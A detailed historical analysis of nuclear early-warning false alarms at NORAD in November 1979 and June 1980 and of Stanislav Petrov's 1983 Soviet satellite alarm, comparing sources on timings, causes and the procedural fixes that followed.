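Brown wrote that the conference had judged the threat "clearly, correctly and conclusively" to be spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The National Security Archive appears to contradict him. In its summary of the documents it published in 2020, it wrote that NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway". Taken literally, this would mean that NORAD judged the attack to be real more than two minutes after the conference had dismissed it.

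The summary probably omits the word "no" by mistake. In almost the same words, the Air Force Historical Foundation says that after the same eight minutes NORAD assessed that "no strategic attack was underway". Travaglini, who cites the 2020 documents, also reports that NORAD's commander declared a false alarm, after about six minutes. When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD after the incident, its officers told him that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. If NORAD had concluded that 1,400 missiles were on their way, a missile attack conference with the president should have followed, but none took place.

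That leaves a smaller difference, between six minutes and eight. Brown counted from the first alarm to the conference's judgment, while the Air Force Historical Foundation counts from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment. NORAD may have issued a formal statement of confidence after the people on the call had agreed. The two counts may also have started at different moments. Either explanation would make the accounts compatible, but neither source gives enough detail to choose between them.

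The two minutes would matter in a real attack of this kind. Travaglini puts the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at 10 to 15 minutes. A judgment after six minutes leaves four to nine minutes before the first impacts, and one after eight leaves two to seven. If the first doubts had come that late, they would have left hardly any time to call the president and explain the evidence. Because people doubted the warning within a minute, they could spend the rest of the call checking it.

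### How test data reached the live system

Travaglini's reconstruction shows that officers deliberately loaded a tape into a test device that they believed was not connected to the live system. In the best-known version, someone put the wrong tape into the computer, and Forden likewise writes that a realistic training tape had been "inadvertently inserted" into the warning computer. The National Security Archive calls the press version a distortion, because simulation software for testing NORAD's new computer system, the 427M, had somehow transferred into the live display.

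The device was a message generator and recorder that officers had used since 1978 to feed recorded warning messages into NORAD's communications segment. On 9 November they first tried a tape whose messages were tagged as test data, but the device and the computers did not connect properly. They then tried another tape, the "NJ scenario". Its messages had no such tag, and officers had used it before to show that untagged data would override tagged test data. The equipment responded ambiguously, and the officers did not think it had connected.

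The device then transmitted the scenario, though there is no evidence that anyone told it to. At about the same time, the circuit that carried satellite data through Buckley, an air base in Colorado, was briefly interrupted, and the device ended up connected through a backup path. The last real message from Buckley had been number 001, and the scenario began with number 002. Travaglini does not state the effect, but the computers presumably processed the scenario as a continuation of the satellite data.

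This sequence is plausible but unproven. In March 1980, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported the results of a four-month investigation to the Air Force chief of staff in a letter that the National Security Archive has published. A review board, similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, had run its final test on 14 February and could not reproduce the exact failure of the message generator. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

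NORAD was developing and testing software on the computers it used for live warnings, and it knew that this was a problem. The wrong-tape story also suggests the wrong remedy, because blaming a careless person implies that more careful staff could prevent the next alarm. NORAD officers told Hart that they had recommended a separate computer for testing and that the request had been refused for "lack of funds". Travaglini traces a related refusal back to 1974, when NORAD asked for a fourth computer segment on which to develop its own software. NORAD then did the work in a partitioned part of the 427M network, where a single bad connection could link the test device to the live system.

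### Aircraft in the air

Within a minute, officers began to doubt that the attack was real, but aircraft took off anyway. NORAD alerted its interceptors, fighters meant to shoot down bombers, and ten of them launched. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president or the defense secretary. The doubts may have failed to stop the launches because the computers had spread the alarm to many places automatically, while people had to pass on their doubts by voice.

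The government had trouble explaining why the fighters took off. In late November, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which gave American diplomats at NATO points for briefing the allies, attributed the take-offs to an alert "prior to that time". It added that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within a few minutes. The National Security Archive, following Scott Sagan, says there had been no earlier alert. Travaglini says the crews had orders only to prepare for launch, and that some took off because of poor communications. Brown did not give Carter a reason, but he listed both launches among the problems to correct and said his department was reviewing the procedures.

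It is less clear what happened to the nuclear forces. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force. Forden writes that Minuteman ICBM launch crews received a preliminary warning. This could be consistent with Brown's account, since a crew can receive a warning without changing its readiness. But the National Security Archive's comparison with June 1980 implies that SAC took precautions on both occasions. Brown's account is also surprising because SAC had a standing instruction to alert bomber crews on any indication of attack. He wrote soon after the event with access to the official reports, so his account deserves more weight, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

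Some later accounts describe the incident as much more dangerous than the documents do. Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article for a US military website, that command centres notified the president and that the Soviet Union raised its own alert in response. Brown's memo contradicts the claim about the president, because the call never reached the level that would have included Carter. The declassified correspondence with Moscow does not support the claim about a Soviet alert.

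### Brezhnev's complaint

Pentagon officials told reporters that officers had treated the alert sceptically. According to a summary of the first newspaper report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), they also said the alert was not urgent enough to notify top officials. They presumably meant this to reassure, but it alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

The Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Brezhnev on 13 November, according to Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance (1979). Brezhnev wrote that a false signal of nuclear attack was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He thought it was worse that neither Carter nor the defense secretary had been told, because the world could be on the brink without their knowledge.

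Hart raised the same objection when he visited NORAD. Brown answered that the conference had established that the warning was false, so there was no need to call the president. That answer is reasonable for an alarm that officers can disprove in six minutes, since Carter would have joined in time to hear a confused discussion and could have added nothing to the sensor data. It would have been weaker if the check had taken twice as long, because the president would have lost most of his time to decide.

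The Americans disagreed about how to reply. Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called the message an "opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO was due to decide in December whether to deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom expected Moscow to use the false alarm to turn public opinion against the plan. He wanted a sharp answer. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to send another protest then. Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside that argument.

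In his memo of 16 November, published by the National Security Archive, Shulman was more critical of the American side. He wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He also asked whether Americans would not be concerned if they learned that a similar Soviet alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air. He found the draft reply "gratuitously snotty" and proposed an alternative that called the Soviet concern understandable and explained how the safeguards had worked.

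The side that wanted a harsher reply won, and on 4 December a State Department official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered later that month that it had not meant to start a polemic. Odom may have been right that Moscow saw a propaganda opportunity, since the Soviet news agency TASS soon took the same position in public. But Brezhnev's concern about false warnings was reasonable whatever his motives, and the American reply did not address it.

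### Keeping tests apart from live warnings

Brown told Carter that the Pentagon had ruled out a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer of a new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast, not yet in service, classified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, during a satellite test, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real.

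Neither event led to any military reaction. Everyone involved in the 6 March test had been briefed at least 72 hours beforehand and had an open voice line, so they recognised the mistake at once. The new procedures had failed to keep test data out of the live system, but they ensured that people knew what they were looking at. This was especially useful because both errors began in the sensors' own equipment, so the direct lines could have carried the same false data.

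Moving the testing elsewhere was a more lasting remedy. Hartinger's letter of March 1980 listed a test facility separate from Cheyenne Mountain among the main remaining tasks. By May 1981, according to GAO, NORAD had built one in Colorado Springs, where programmers could develop and test all software away from the operational system. NORAD also set up a unit to supervise tests and exercises involving live systems. Smith reports that the unit now handles about 150 test and exercise configurations a year, keeps all participants on a voice call throughout, and has had no incident in any test it has overseen since 1980. That is a good record if correct, but the article reporting it was published by the military.

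The Soviet Union had a similar alarm in January 1978, when a radar commander's demonstration for a visiting official produced a false warning of an attack from China. Podvig also records an alarm in March 1979, when the Soviet system processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as a real one. That alarm did not activate the launch procedure either.

The commander in 1978 knew he was running a demonstration, so a phone call beforehand would have kept anyone from taking the alarm seriously. The testers at NORAD did not realise their device was transmitting, so they could not have warned anyone in time. The Soviet officers also had fewer sources to check the alarm against. Their warning satellites did not formally enter service until December 1982 and were designed to watch American missile fields, so they could hardly have confirmed or ruled out a launch from China.

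The 1978 alarm ended about seven minutes before the projected impact. This figure cannot be compared directly with Brown's six minutes, which are counted from the first alarm. Podvig does not say when the Soviet alarm began or how the command centre established that it was false.

### The three times

| Interval | NORAD, 9 November 1979 |
|---|---|
| Time to doubt | Under one minute at SAC and the NMCC, and about one minute at NORAD |
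| Time to judgment | Under six minutes by Brown's account, or eight by the Air Force Historical Foundation's |
| Time to cause | About two days at most to identify test data as the source; the exact failure remained unexplained |

The figures for how long it took to doubt the alarm and reach a judgment come mainly from Brown, who was defending the warning system, but what NORAD's officers told Hart also suggests that doubt arose early. By 11 November, newspapers were attributing the alarm to a simulated attack that had entered the live system. The review board ran its last test 97 days after the alarm and still could not make the device fail in the same way.

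## Knowing a warning is false before knowing why: NORAD, June 1980

Between 28 May and 6 June 1980, NORAD's equipment sent out three more false warnings of attack. This time the cause was a failing part that changed the numbers in routine messages, not test data entering the live system. Officers correctly rejected the warnings without knowing the cause, but they could not stop the false data, and the same equipment raised another alarm three days after the most serious one.

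### How zeros became missiles

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the fault to President Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's main computers analysed the sensor data, and a minicomputer then turned the results into messages that appeared automatically on screens at SAC, the NMCC and the alternate NMCC. The main computers worked properly, but the minicomputer on one channel, channel B, malfunctioned.

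NORAD continuously tested its lines by sending filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that the failing circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and that the affected fields and command posts varied at random. A field of 0000 could become 0002, 0200 or 2020, and an officer would see 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

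The senators do not explain why the digit was a 2. In the usual binary codes, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one bit stuck in the wrong state would be enough to turn a 0 into a 2. But 9 and 6 each differ from 0 by two bits, so one stuck bit would not produce two of the false counts, 9,000 on 28 May and 6 on 6 June. The circuit may have failed in more than one way, or someone may have recorded the counts wrongly.

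NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because their data bypassed the minicomputer. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages. If an officer at SAC saw 200 missiles and telephoned NORAD, the person who answered would see none, and neither could tell where the difference arose. In November 1979, the false data had entered upstream of all the screens, so every post saw the same attack.

### Three alarms in ten days

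On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the alternate NMCC's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody took protective steps, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment might send a false item two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980, which would have made it hard to notice that one of them was recurring.

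The alarm of 3 June began at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time and lasted much longer. In the table, the times up to minute 12 and the last two come mainly from Brown's memo. The others come from *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a captain on NORAD's operations staff.

| Time since the first false missiles | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs |
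| 18 seconds | The count rises, reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 minutes | The NMCC's display shows 200 SLBMs |
| About 14 minutes | The NMCC convenes a missile display conference |
| About 15 minutes | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| About 24 minutes | The NMCC convenes a threat assessment conference |
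| About 26 minutes | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 29 minutes | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's duty controller may have had reason to doubt the count before he sent the crews out. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC's staff telephoned NORAD about the display and learned that NORAD had no sign of any submarine launch. They mention the call before the order to start engines but don't give its time. The doubt would have made no difference under SAC's rules, which called for an alert on any indication of attack. Brown (1980) explained why in *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter. SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but they now waited on the ground, so SAC had to raise their readiness on any missile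 warning, however unlikely it might look in retrospect.

SAC's display soon cleared, and its commander had the crews shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. The president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, and an officer at the NMCC told its crew to hold there. These details come from a 4 June Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. The New York Times later reported that missile crews had also gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had received word of the warning, but the fact sheet mentions neither.

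On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the display at the NMCC showed 6 missiles and the one at the alternate NMCC showed 2,020. SAC again sent crews to start their engines, and the NMCC convened a missile display conference after two minutes. According to Budura, NORAD formally stated after three and a half minutes that there was no attack, and the conference ended after four. False counts kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert at minute 17.

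GAO is probably mistaken in listing 6 June among the threat assessment conferences. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written for Brzezinski the same day, reports that officers had kept the alarm below that level and that the president's aircraft had not moved. The Pentagon had opened a permanent telephone link between SAC, NORAD and the NMCC after the first alarm, so NORAD could tell the others at once that its sensors showed nothing. The officers had also seen the same kind of error three days earlier. Together, the link and this experience probably explain why the conference calls lasted only two minutes, compared with about 18 on 3 June.

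### Three grounds for rejecting the data

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They had three grounds:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The displays did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

Officers could easily check that the sensors were reporting no missiles. NORAD's officers could see sensor reports on the same boards as the computer's output, and SAC and the NMCC had direct lines from the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars. SAC had no direct line from the BMEWS radars, the supposed source of the 2,020 ICBMs in its warning, but the satellites should have detected that many launches.

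The sequence of events made no sense as an attack plan. The displayed count rose from two missiles to 200 in 18 seconds, the submarine missiles disappeared, and land-based missiles appeared in their place. Shortly after the first conference began, the NMCC's screen showed 220 ICBMs, all of them already landed. But an ICBM takes about 30 minutes to arrive, SAC had seen its first false ICBMs only about ten minutes earlier, and nothing had exploded.

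NORAD was supposed to be sending every post the same analysis, so if one post's display showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed none, at least one had to be wrong. Forden writes that many officers took this alarm less seriously than the one in November, which had been coherent and looked the same at every post.

The inconsistencies were partly luck, since a circuit that put the same number into every message would have produced a more convincing alarm. An illogical display or a mismatch between two posts shows only that the equipment is faulty, and a country with faulty equipment can still be under attack. The only evidence that no missiles were coming was that the sensors were working and had detected none.

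Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An enemy might even introduce such data deliberately. The senators thought checklists would be essential under the stress of a real attack but doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. They left open whether the controllers' training struck the right balance between following a checklist and using judgment.

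The conference calls on 3 June give some support to this worry. NORAD had assessed the data as false about a minute after the first call began, yet nine minutes later the NMCC's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference. The senators explain this as a way of ending the incident and making sure everybody knew there was no threat. But convening that conference also triggered protective steps, which led the Pacific Command's aircraft to take off and stay up for several hours. The officers had procedures for a possible attack and for a confirmed one, but apparently no simple way to close an alarm they didn't believe and couldn't explain.

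The delay would have been serious in a real submarine attack. The NMCC convened its first call 14 minutes after SAC first saw false SLBMs, and by then many real ones would have landed. But the NMCC saw no threatening missiles until minute 12, so for most of that time only SAC had an alarm to explain.

### The search for the faulty part

On 4 June, Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, answered two questions Carter had asked the day before. The first was whether "the two computer systems" were connected. Brzezinski told him they were, but that the connection had apparently not made them behave alike. Carter had also asked what triggered the display, and Brzezinski wrote, "They do not yet know." He added that this and earlier incidents had disturbed the Defense Department enough for William Perry, then a senior official there, to lead a panel of experts on a wider review.

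A Pentagon team went to SAC and NORAD on 5 June and, according to the Department of Defense, verified the source of the trouble. By then NORAD had installed what Budura calls a "software trap", a program meant to recognise the error if it returned and stop the false data from going out. The error returned the next day, and the trap did not catch it in time. Brown doesn't say why, but a program written to catch the errors of 3 June might well have missed a different arrangement of random digits, and the engineers had to write it before they understood the fault.

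By 7 June Brown could tell Carter that all three alarms came from the same minicomputer, but identifying the part responsible was harder. In mid-June the Pentagon's computer experts settled on a "suspect integrated circuit", though they were not certain, and the press soon learned that it cost 46 cents. On 12 July Brown reported that NORAD "has been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside this, according to the National Security Archive.

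An intermittent fault is hard to prove because a part that works on the test bench may still have failed in service. Still, by 21 July NORAD was attributing the alarms to a bad chip on a transmitter board. Hart and Goldwater list further laboratory work that identified the chip as a type 74175 and ruled out the tarnish on its pins as the cause. There is strong evidence that the minicomputer was at fault, since all three alarms occurred while NORAD was using the same configuration and produced similar nonsense. But nobody made the specific chip fail again, so the conclusion that it was responsible rests on analysis after the event.

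### Whether NORAD reproduced the error on purpose

The sources disagree about what NORAD was doing on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater write that it ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, "hoping to reproduce the erroneous data", and succeeded. GAO likewise says the failure happened during operational testing. In his memo of 7 June, Brown calls the event a recurrence that the new software had failed to prevent, and does not mention an experiment. The National Security Archive also noted that the senators' account conflicts with Brown's July statement that the circuit would not fail again, and suggested that later attempts to reproduce the error may have failed.

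These accounts can be reconciled. Budura confirms that NORAD put its computers back into the 3 June configuration. The engineers probably reconnected the equipment, waited for the fault to appear, and relied on the software trap to contain it. If so, they were trying to reproduce the error but could not trigger it on command, so the false missiles would still have surprised the officers at SAC. Later tests of the circuit could have failed without contradicting any of this.

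If that is right, the partial diagnosis made the second alarm more likely. NORAD ran a suspect system on lines whose warnings could send bomber crews to their aircraft, apparently because it thought it understood the error well enough to catch it. Brown may have left out the experiment because he did not know about it the day after the alarm, or because it would have embarrassed the department. Neither his memo nor the White House note indicates that the other command posts had agreed to the experiment.

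### Repairs and SAC's new rule

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which avoided the faulty minicomputer. In the switch, it lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail, and Brown called the move a temporary expedient. Both Hart and Goldwater's report and GAO's describe the longer-term changes.

| Change | Weakness it addressed |
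|---|---|
| Filler messages no longer contain fields for missile counts | One wrong digit could turn a line check into an attack warning |
| Software traces each message through preparation to check that the output matches the input | Nothing caught errors introduced after the analysis |
| A display at NORAD shows what it is sending | NORAD could not see the false warnings |
| An alarm sounds at NORAD when a message with missile counts goes out | False warnings could leave unnoticed |
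| NORAD's commander releases all outgoing warnings | Computers could send a warning before anyone had reviewed it |

Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way of detecting corrupted messages. The sender calculates a short code from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a digit has changed on the way, the two codes will almost certainly differ. The check works only if the sender calculates the code before the message reaches the faulty part.

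These repairs did not require certainty about the chip, because they would expose the same kind of error whichever component caused it. This was useful because Brown had warned Carter to expect another false alarm some day from an unrelated malfunction. Brown relied on "human safeguards" to catch it, though he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

SAC's rule for alerting its crews changed as well. As Budura sets out the new rule, SAC would apparently not raise its readiness unless it had one of the following:

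- a NORAD statement of medium or high confidence in the warning;
- data received directly from the satellites; or
- data received directly from PAVE PAWS, if the satellites were out of service.

Neither June alarm would have met these conditions, so the crews would have stayed in their quarters. The new rule also added little delay for SAC, because the direct satellite data should arrive as early as NORAD's analysis of them. The rule would not have prevented every false alert. NORAD expressed high confidence in the Mount Hebo radar in October 1979, and a similar report could still have sent crews to their aircraft.

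The Joint Chiefs' staff had to explain the interim procedures more than once. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report by Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen, describes a clarifying message on 12 June and a conference call with the major commands the next day to make sure they understood the procedures. The government declassified the report in January 2025 but withheld the passage on what the commands were told.

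Odom wanted more than repairs. Soon after the second June alarm, he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, because "the JCS and SAC cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so "in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Better message checks would reduce the number of false alarms, and Odom's proposal would make any that still occurred less dangerous.

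Accounts differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", but described no such event. Soviet diplomats did bring up the alerts in Moscow and in Washington, where Secretary of State Edmund Muskie assured the ambassador that human judgment stood between a false signal and war. The published record supports the senators' conclusion about the alarms of 3 and 6 June, since nobody took an irreversible step or brought the president into the conference.

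### Brzezinski's phone call

The best-known story about these alarms has no settled date. In Gates's memoir, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning and tells him that about 250 Soviet missiles are coming. Brzezinski tells him to confirm that SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls back to say the number is now 2,200. Brzezinski has not woken his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he plans to call Carter, Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show no launches.

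In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. Later accounts date it to 3 June 1980, including Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), as revised in March 2020 to take account of newly declassified documents, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

The time of day is the best evidence for the June date. The November alarm came in the morning, when Brzezinski was unlikely to be in bed, while the threat assessment conference of 3 June ran from about 2.50 to 2.58 a.m. in Washington. Odom was on that call, and the headline of a later National Security Archive collection quotes him: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

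The missile counts also fit June slightly better than November. A jump from the low hundreds to 2,200 resembles the faulty circuit's random 2s and zeros more than the test scenario's 1,400 missiles. This is weak support, because the fault would not readily produce the number 250, and the November display also included more than 200 submarine missiles.

However, Gates writes that someone had mistakenly put exercise tapes into the computer, which is the popular explanation of the November alarm. Kimball changes the date but keeps a similar cause, so his account combines the date of one alarm with the cause of another. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, and either man could have merged the two events.

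Documents written at the time also give reason to doubt the story's drama. Brzezinski's memo of 4 June does not mention a call, although he may already have told Carter about it in person. If Odom addressed his remark about monitoring the conference to Brzezinski, as he did most of his notes on missile warnings, it was a strange thing to write to someone he had telephoned three times that night. And by the time the threat assessment conference began, NORAD had assessed the data as false and SAC's engines were off. Odom could have passed on the numbers before he heard the assessment, but there was little time for three calls.

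The other night-time alarms fit Gates's account less well. Odom joined the Mount Hebo conference at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, but it concerned only one missile, and Odom's memo that day indicates that Brzezinski was not on the line. The 28 May alarm lasted only seconds. If the call took place much as Gates tells it, 3 June 1980 is the most likely date. The claim that Brzezinski was within a minute of waking the president rests on his own recollection, retold by Gates.

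### The three times

| Interval | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to doubt | Probably within 2 minutes, if SAC's call to NORAD came before the engine-start order | Almost at once |
| Time to judgment | 2–3 minutes by Brown's account; about 15 minutes to NORAD's assessment in Budura's chronology | About 3.5 minutes to NORAD's formal statement |
| Time to cause | Two to four days to trace the minicomputer; about 11 days to name a suspect chip | The minicomputer by the next day; about 8 days to name a suspect chip |

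The accounts disagree most about how quickly the 3 June warning was judged false. Brown told Carter that "the appropriate people" had recognised both false indications within two to three minutes, and NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported a similar figure from officials. Brown was preparing answers for the press, and his figure may reflect when individual officers stopped believing their screens. Budura's figure of 15 minutes refers to a NORAD assessment during a conference. The officers at SAC could have been sure much earlier, but the people on the other lines had not yet agreed.

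## Doubt drawn from expectation: Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. During the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers had checked their screens against satellites and radars that showed no attack. Petrov's alarm came from a satellite, and the main Soviet radars could not have confirmed it for some minutes, so he relied much more on what he expected a real attack to look like and on what he knew about the warning system.

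### Watching the missile fields from the side

The satellites belonged to Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), a system the Soviet military formally accepted for service in December 1982. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that carried it from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km and back, twice a day. A satellite moves slowest at the far end of such an orbit, so each one spent hours at a time high above the northern hemisphere.

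Oko's sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The designers therefore chose orbits from which the American missile fields appeared near the edge of the Earth's disc, where a rising missile would soon have empty space behind it. Podvig calculates that this worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. That gave each satellite about six useful hours a day.

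Four satellites could cover the missile fields around the clock, but the full design had nine. The extra satellites were partly spares. They also allowed several satellites to view the same area at once, so that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, was less likely to blind all of them together. The designers thus knew that reflections were a danger, but their protection was incomplete in September 1983. Podvig counts seven working satellites at the time, although many accounts give the planned nine.

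### How sunlight could pass for five missiles

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the positions of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields, and proposed the following sequence:

1. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km above northern Europe. It was night below the satellite but still day in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base controlled a large field of ICBMs.
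2. Because the date was close to the autumn equinox, the sun, Malmstrom and the satellite lined up.
3. There were scattered high clouds over Malmstrom. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one observer. In this alignment they acted more like mirrors and sent a concentrated beam towards the satellite.
4. The clouds were so high that the light passed through little of the air that would normally have absorbed its infrared part.
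5. The sensor registered a bright infrared spot like the hot gas behind a rocket. As other clouds caught the light, more spots appeared, and the count rose from one to five.

The edge-on view was supposed to prevent this, because infrared light from the ground had to cross so much air to reach the satellite that the air absorbed most of it. But the same angle allowed the satellite to detect a mirror-like reflection that came from above most of that air.

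Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess. They support it by pointing out that in 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping an extra satellite over the Atlantic, so that a reflection that dazzled one satellite would miss another. This is fairly weak evidence, because the extra satellite also kept the missile fields in view when other satellites failed, as they often did.

According to Podvig, the Soviet inquiry blamed the software, finding that it had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Two participants give more detail in *Зона ответственности* ("Area of Responsibility"), a collection of memoirs about the warning forces compiled by Поздеев (2019). Yevgeny Gavrilin, a colonel who represented the Defence Ministry's procurement side, recalled that the false detection came as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between day and night. He compared the effect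 to being dazzled when driving out of a tunnel. Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defence and space-defence forces, wrote that the program was not ready for increased solar activity.

Most of these accounts are consistent with each other. Forden and colleagues explain where the light came from, and the inquiry explained why the software accepted it as a rocket. A satellite above the night side of the Earth and pointed at sunlit Montana would also have had the line between day and night in view, as Gavrilin remembered. Votintsev's explanation of solar activity fits less well, because the term suggests a disturbance on the sun itself rather than a reflection.

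The London research institute Chatham House reports that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and that their readings matched the first warning. This claim is harder to reconcile with the mirror theory, because a mirror-like reflection should have reached only a satellite in the right position. A match would suggest some other fault, perhaps in the shared software. Neither Podvig nor Petrov's commanding officer mentions a match.

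### The minutes at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was a software specialist who took some shifts as duty officer. Votintsev gives Petrov's post as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and programs, and Chatham House reports that he was filling in for a sick colleague that night.

The computer first reported a single launch. By Podvig's account, it reported several more a few minutes later and raised its warning to "missile attack". The computer had also automatically sent the alarm to the command post of the early-warning army, the next level up. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), includes extracts in which Petrov told the Washington Post that he and his crew were "in a state of shock" for 15 seconds. In another interview, quoted by the AI Incident Database, he recalled that he could not reach for the telephone and felt as if he were "sitting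 in a hot frying pan".

The crew then checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Petrov could learn very little from this, because the crew would also have found nothing wrong in a real attack. The checks could show whether the machines were running as designed, but if the inquiry was right, the mistake was in the design.

Besides its main telescope, each satellite carried smaller ones that sent a wide picture in visible and infrared light. The operators saw no launches in that picture. Petrov called the army's command post and reported that the alarm was false.

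It is uncertain how much the operators could have seen. Podvig writes only that the picture did not confirm the launches, while Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check. If glare had caused the main sensor's false reading, it might also have spoiled the operators' picture.

### Testing Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He had heard in many briefings that an American attack would be massive, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and Chatham House adds that he did not expect one to come from a single base. His reasoning was sound for a deliberate first strike, since five missiles would have left most Soviet forces able to retaliate.

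Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an accidental or unauthorised launch, or against a few missiles sent ahead to disrupt the command system. It also depended on the satellites having counted correctly. Podvig concluded in 2002 that the Soviet warning system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. A report of five missiles was therefore weak evidence of the true number, which could have been lower or higher.

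The same reasoning would not have helped at NORAD in November 1979, when the false attack looked exactly as a first strike should. Petrov's expectations helped him recognize the error in 1983 because the false alarm caused by sunlight happened to look like an implausible attack.

He also thought the United States was unlikely to attack without warning. This belief did not depend on what the satellites reported, so it gave him the same reason to doubt every alarm outside a crisis, including one caused by a real surprise attack of any size.

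Not everyone in the Soviet system shared Petrov's expectations. The KGB had been running Operation RYaN since 1981 to look for signs of an American first strike, and on 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Chatham House argues that this tension made the alarm more believable. Podvig concludes nearly the opposite, that even that autumn Petrov could judge a massive American first strike implausible. Both views can be right if they describe different people, but then the outcome depended partly on the expectations of whoever was on duty in the control room.

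Petrov's third reason was that Oko was new and unreliable. Only seven of its first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days, and by 1983, 11 of 31 had destroyed themselves after losing contact with the ground. But a satellite that breaks down usually misses launches rather than reporting false ones. Oko's false alarms were more relevant, and Podvig reports that the operators knew they happened. Even so, a general distrust of the system would have led Petrov to doubt a real warning as much as a false one.

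Petrov's detailed knowledge of the system was more useful. Chatham House reports that the console gave the warning a reliability of "3", the highest level, and that this made him suspicious because he thought the system could not achieve that rating under those conditions. Someone who knew the software less well might have taken the rating as confirmation that the warning was real. The rating was evidence about that particular alarm, but like the nonsensical missile counts of June 1980, it could show only that the equipment was behaving oddly.

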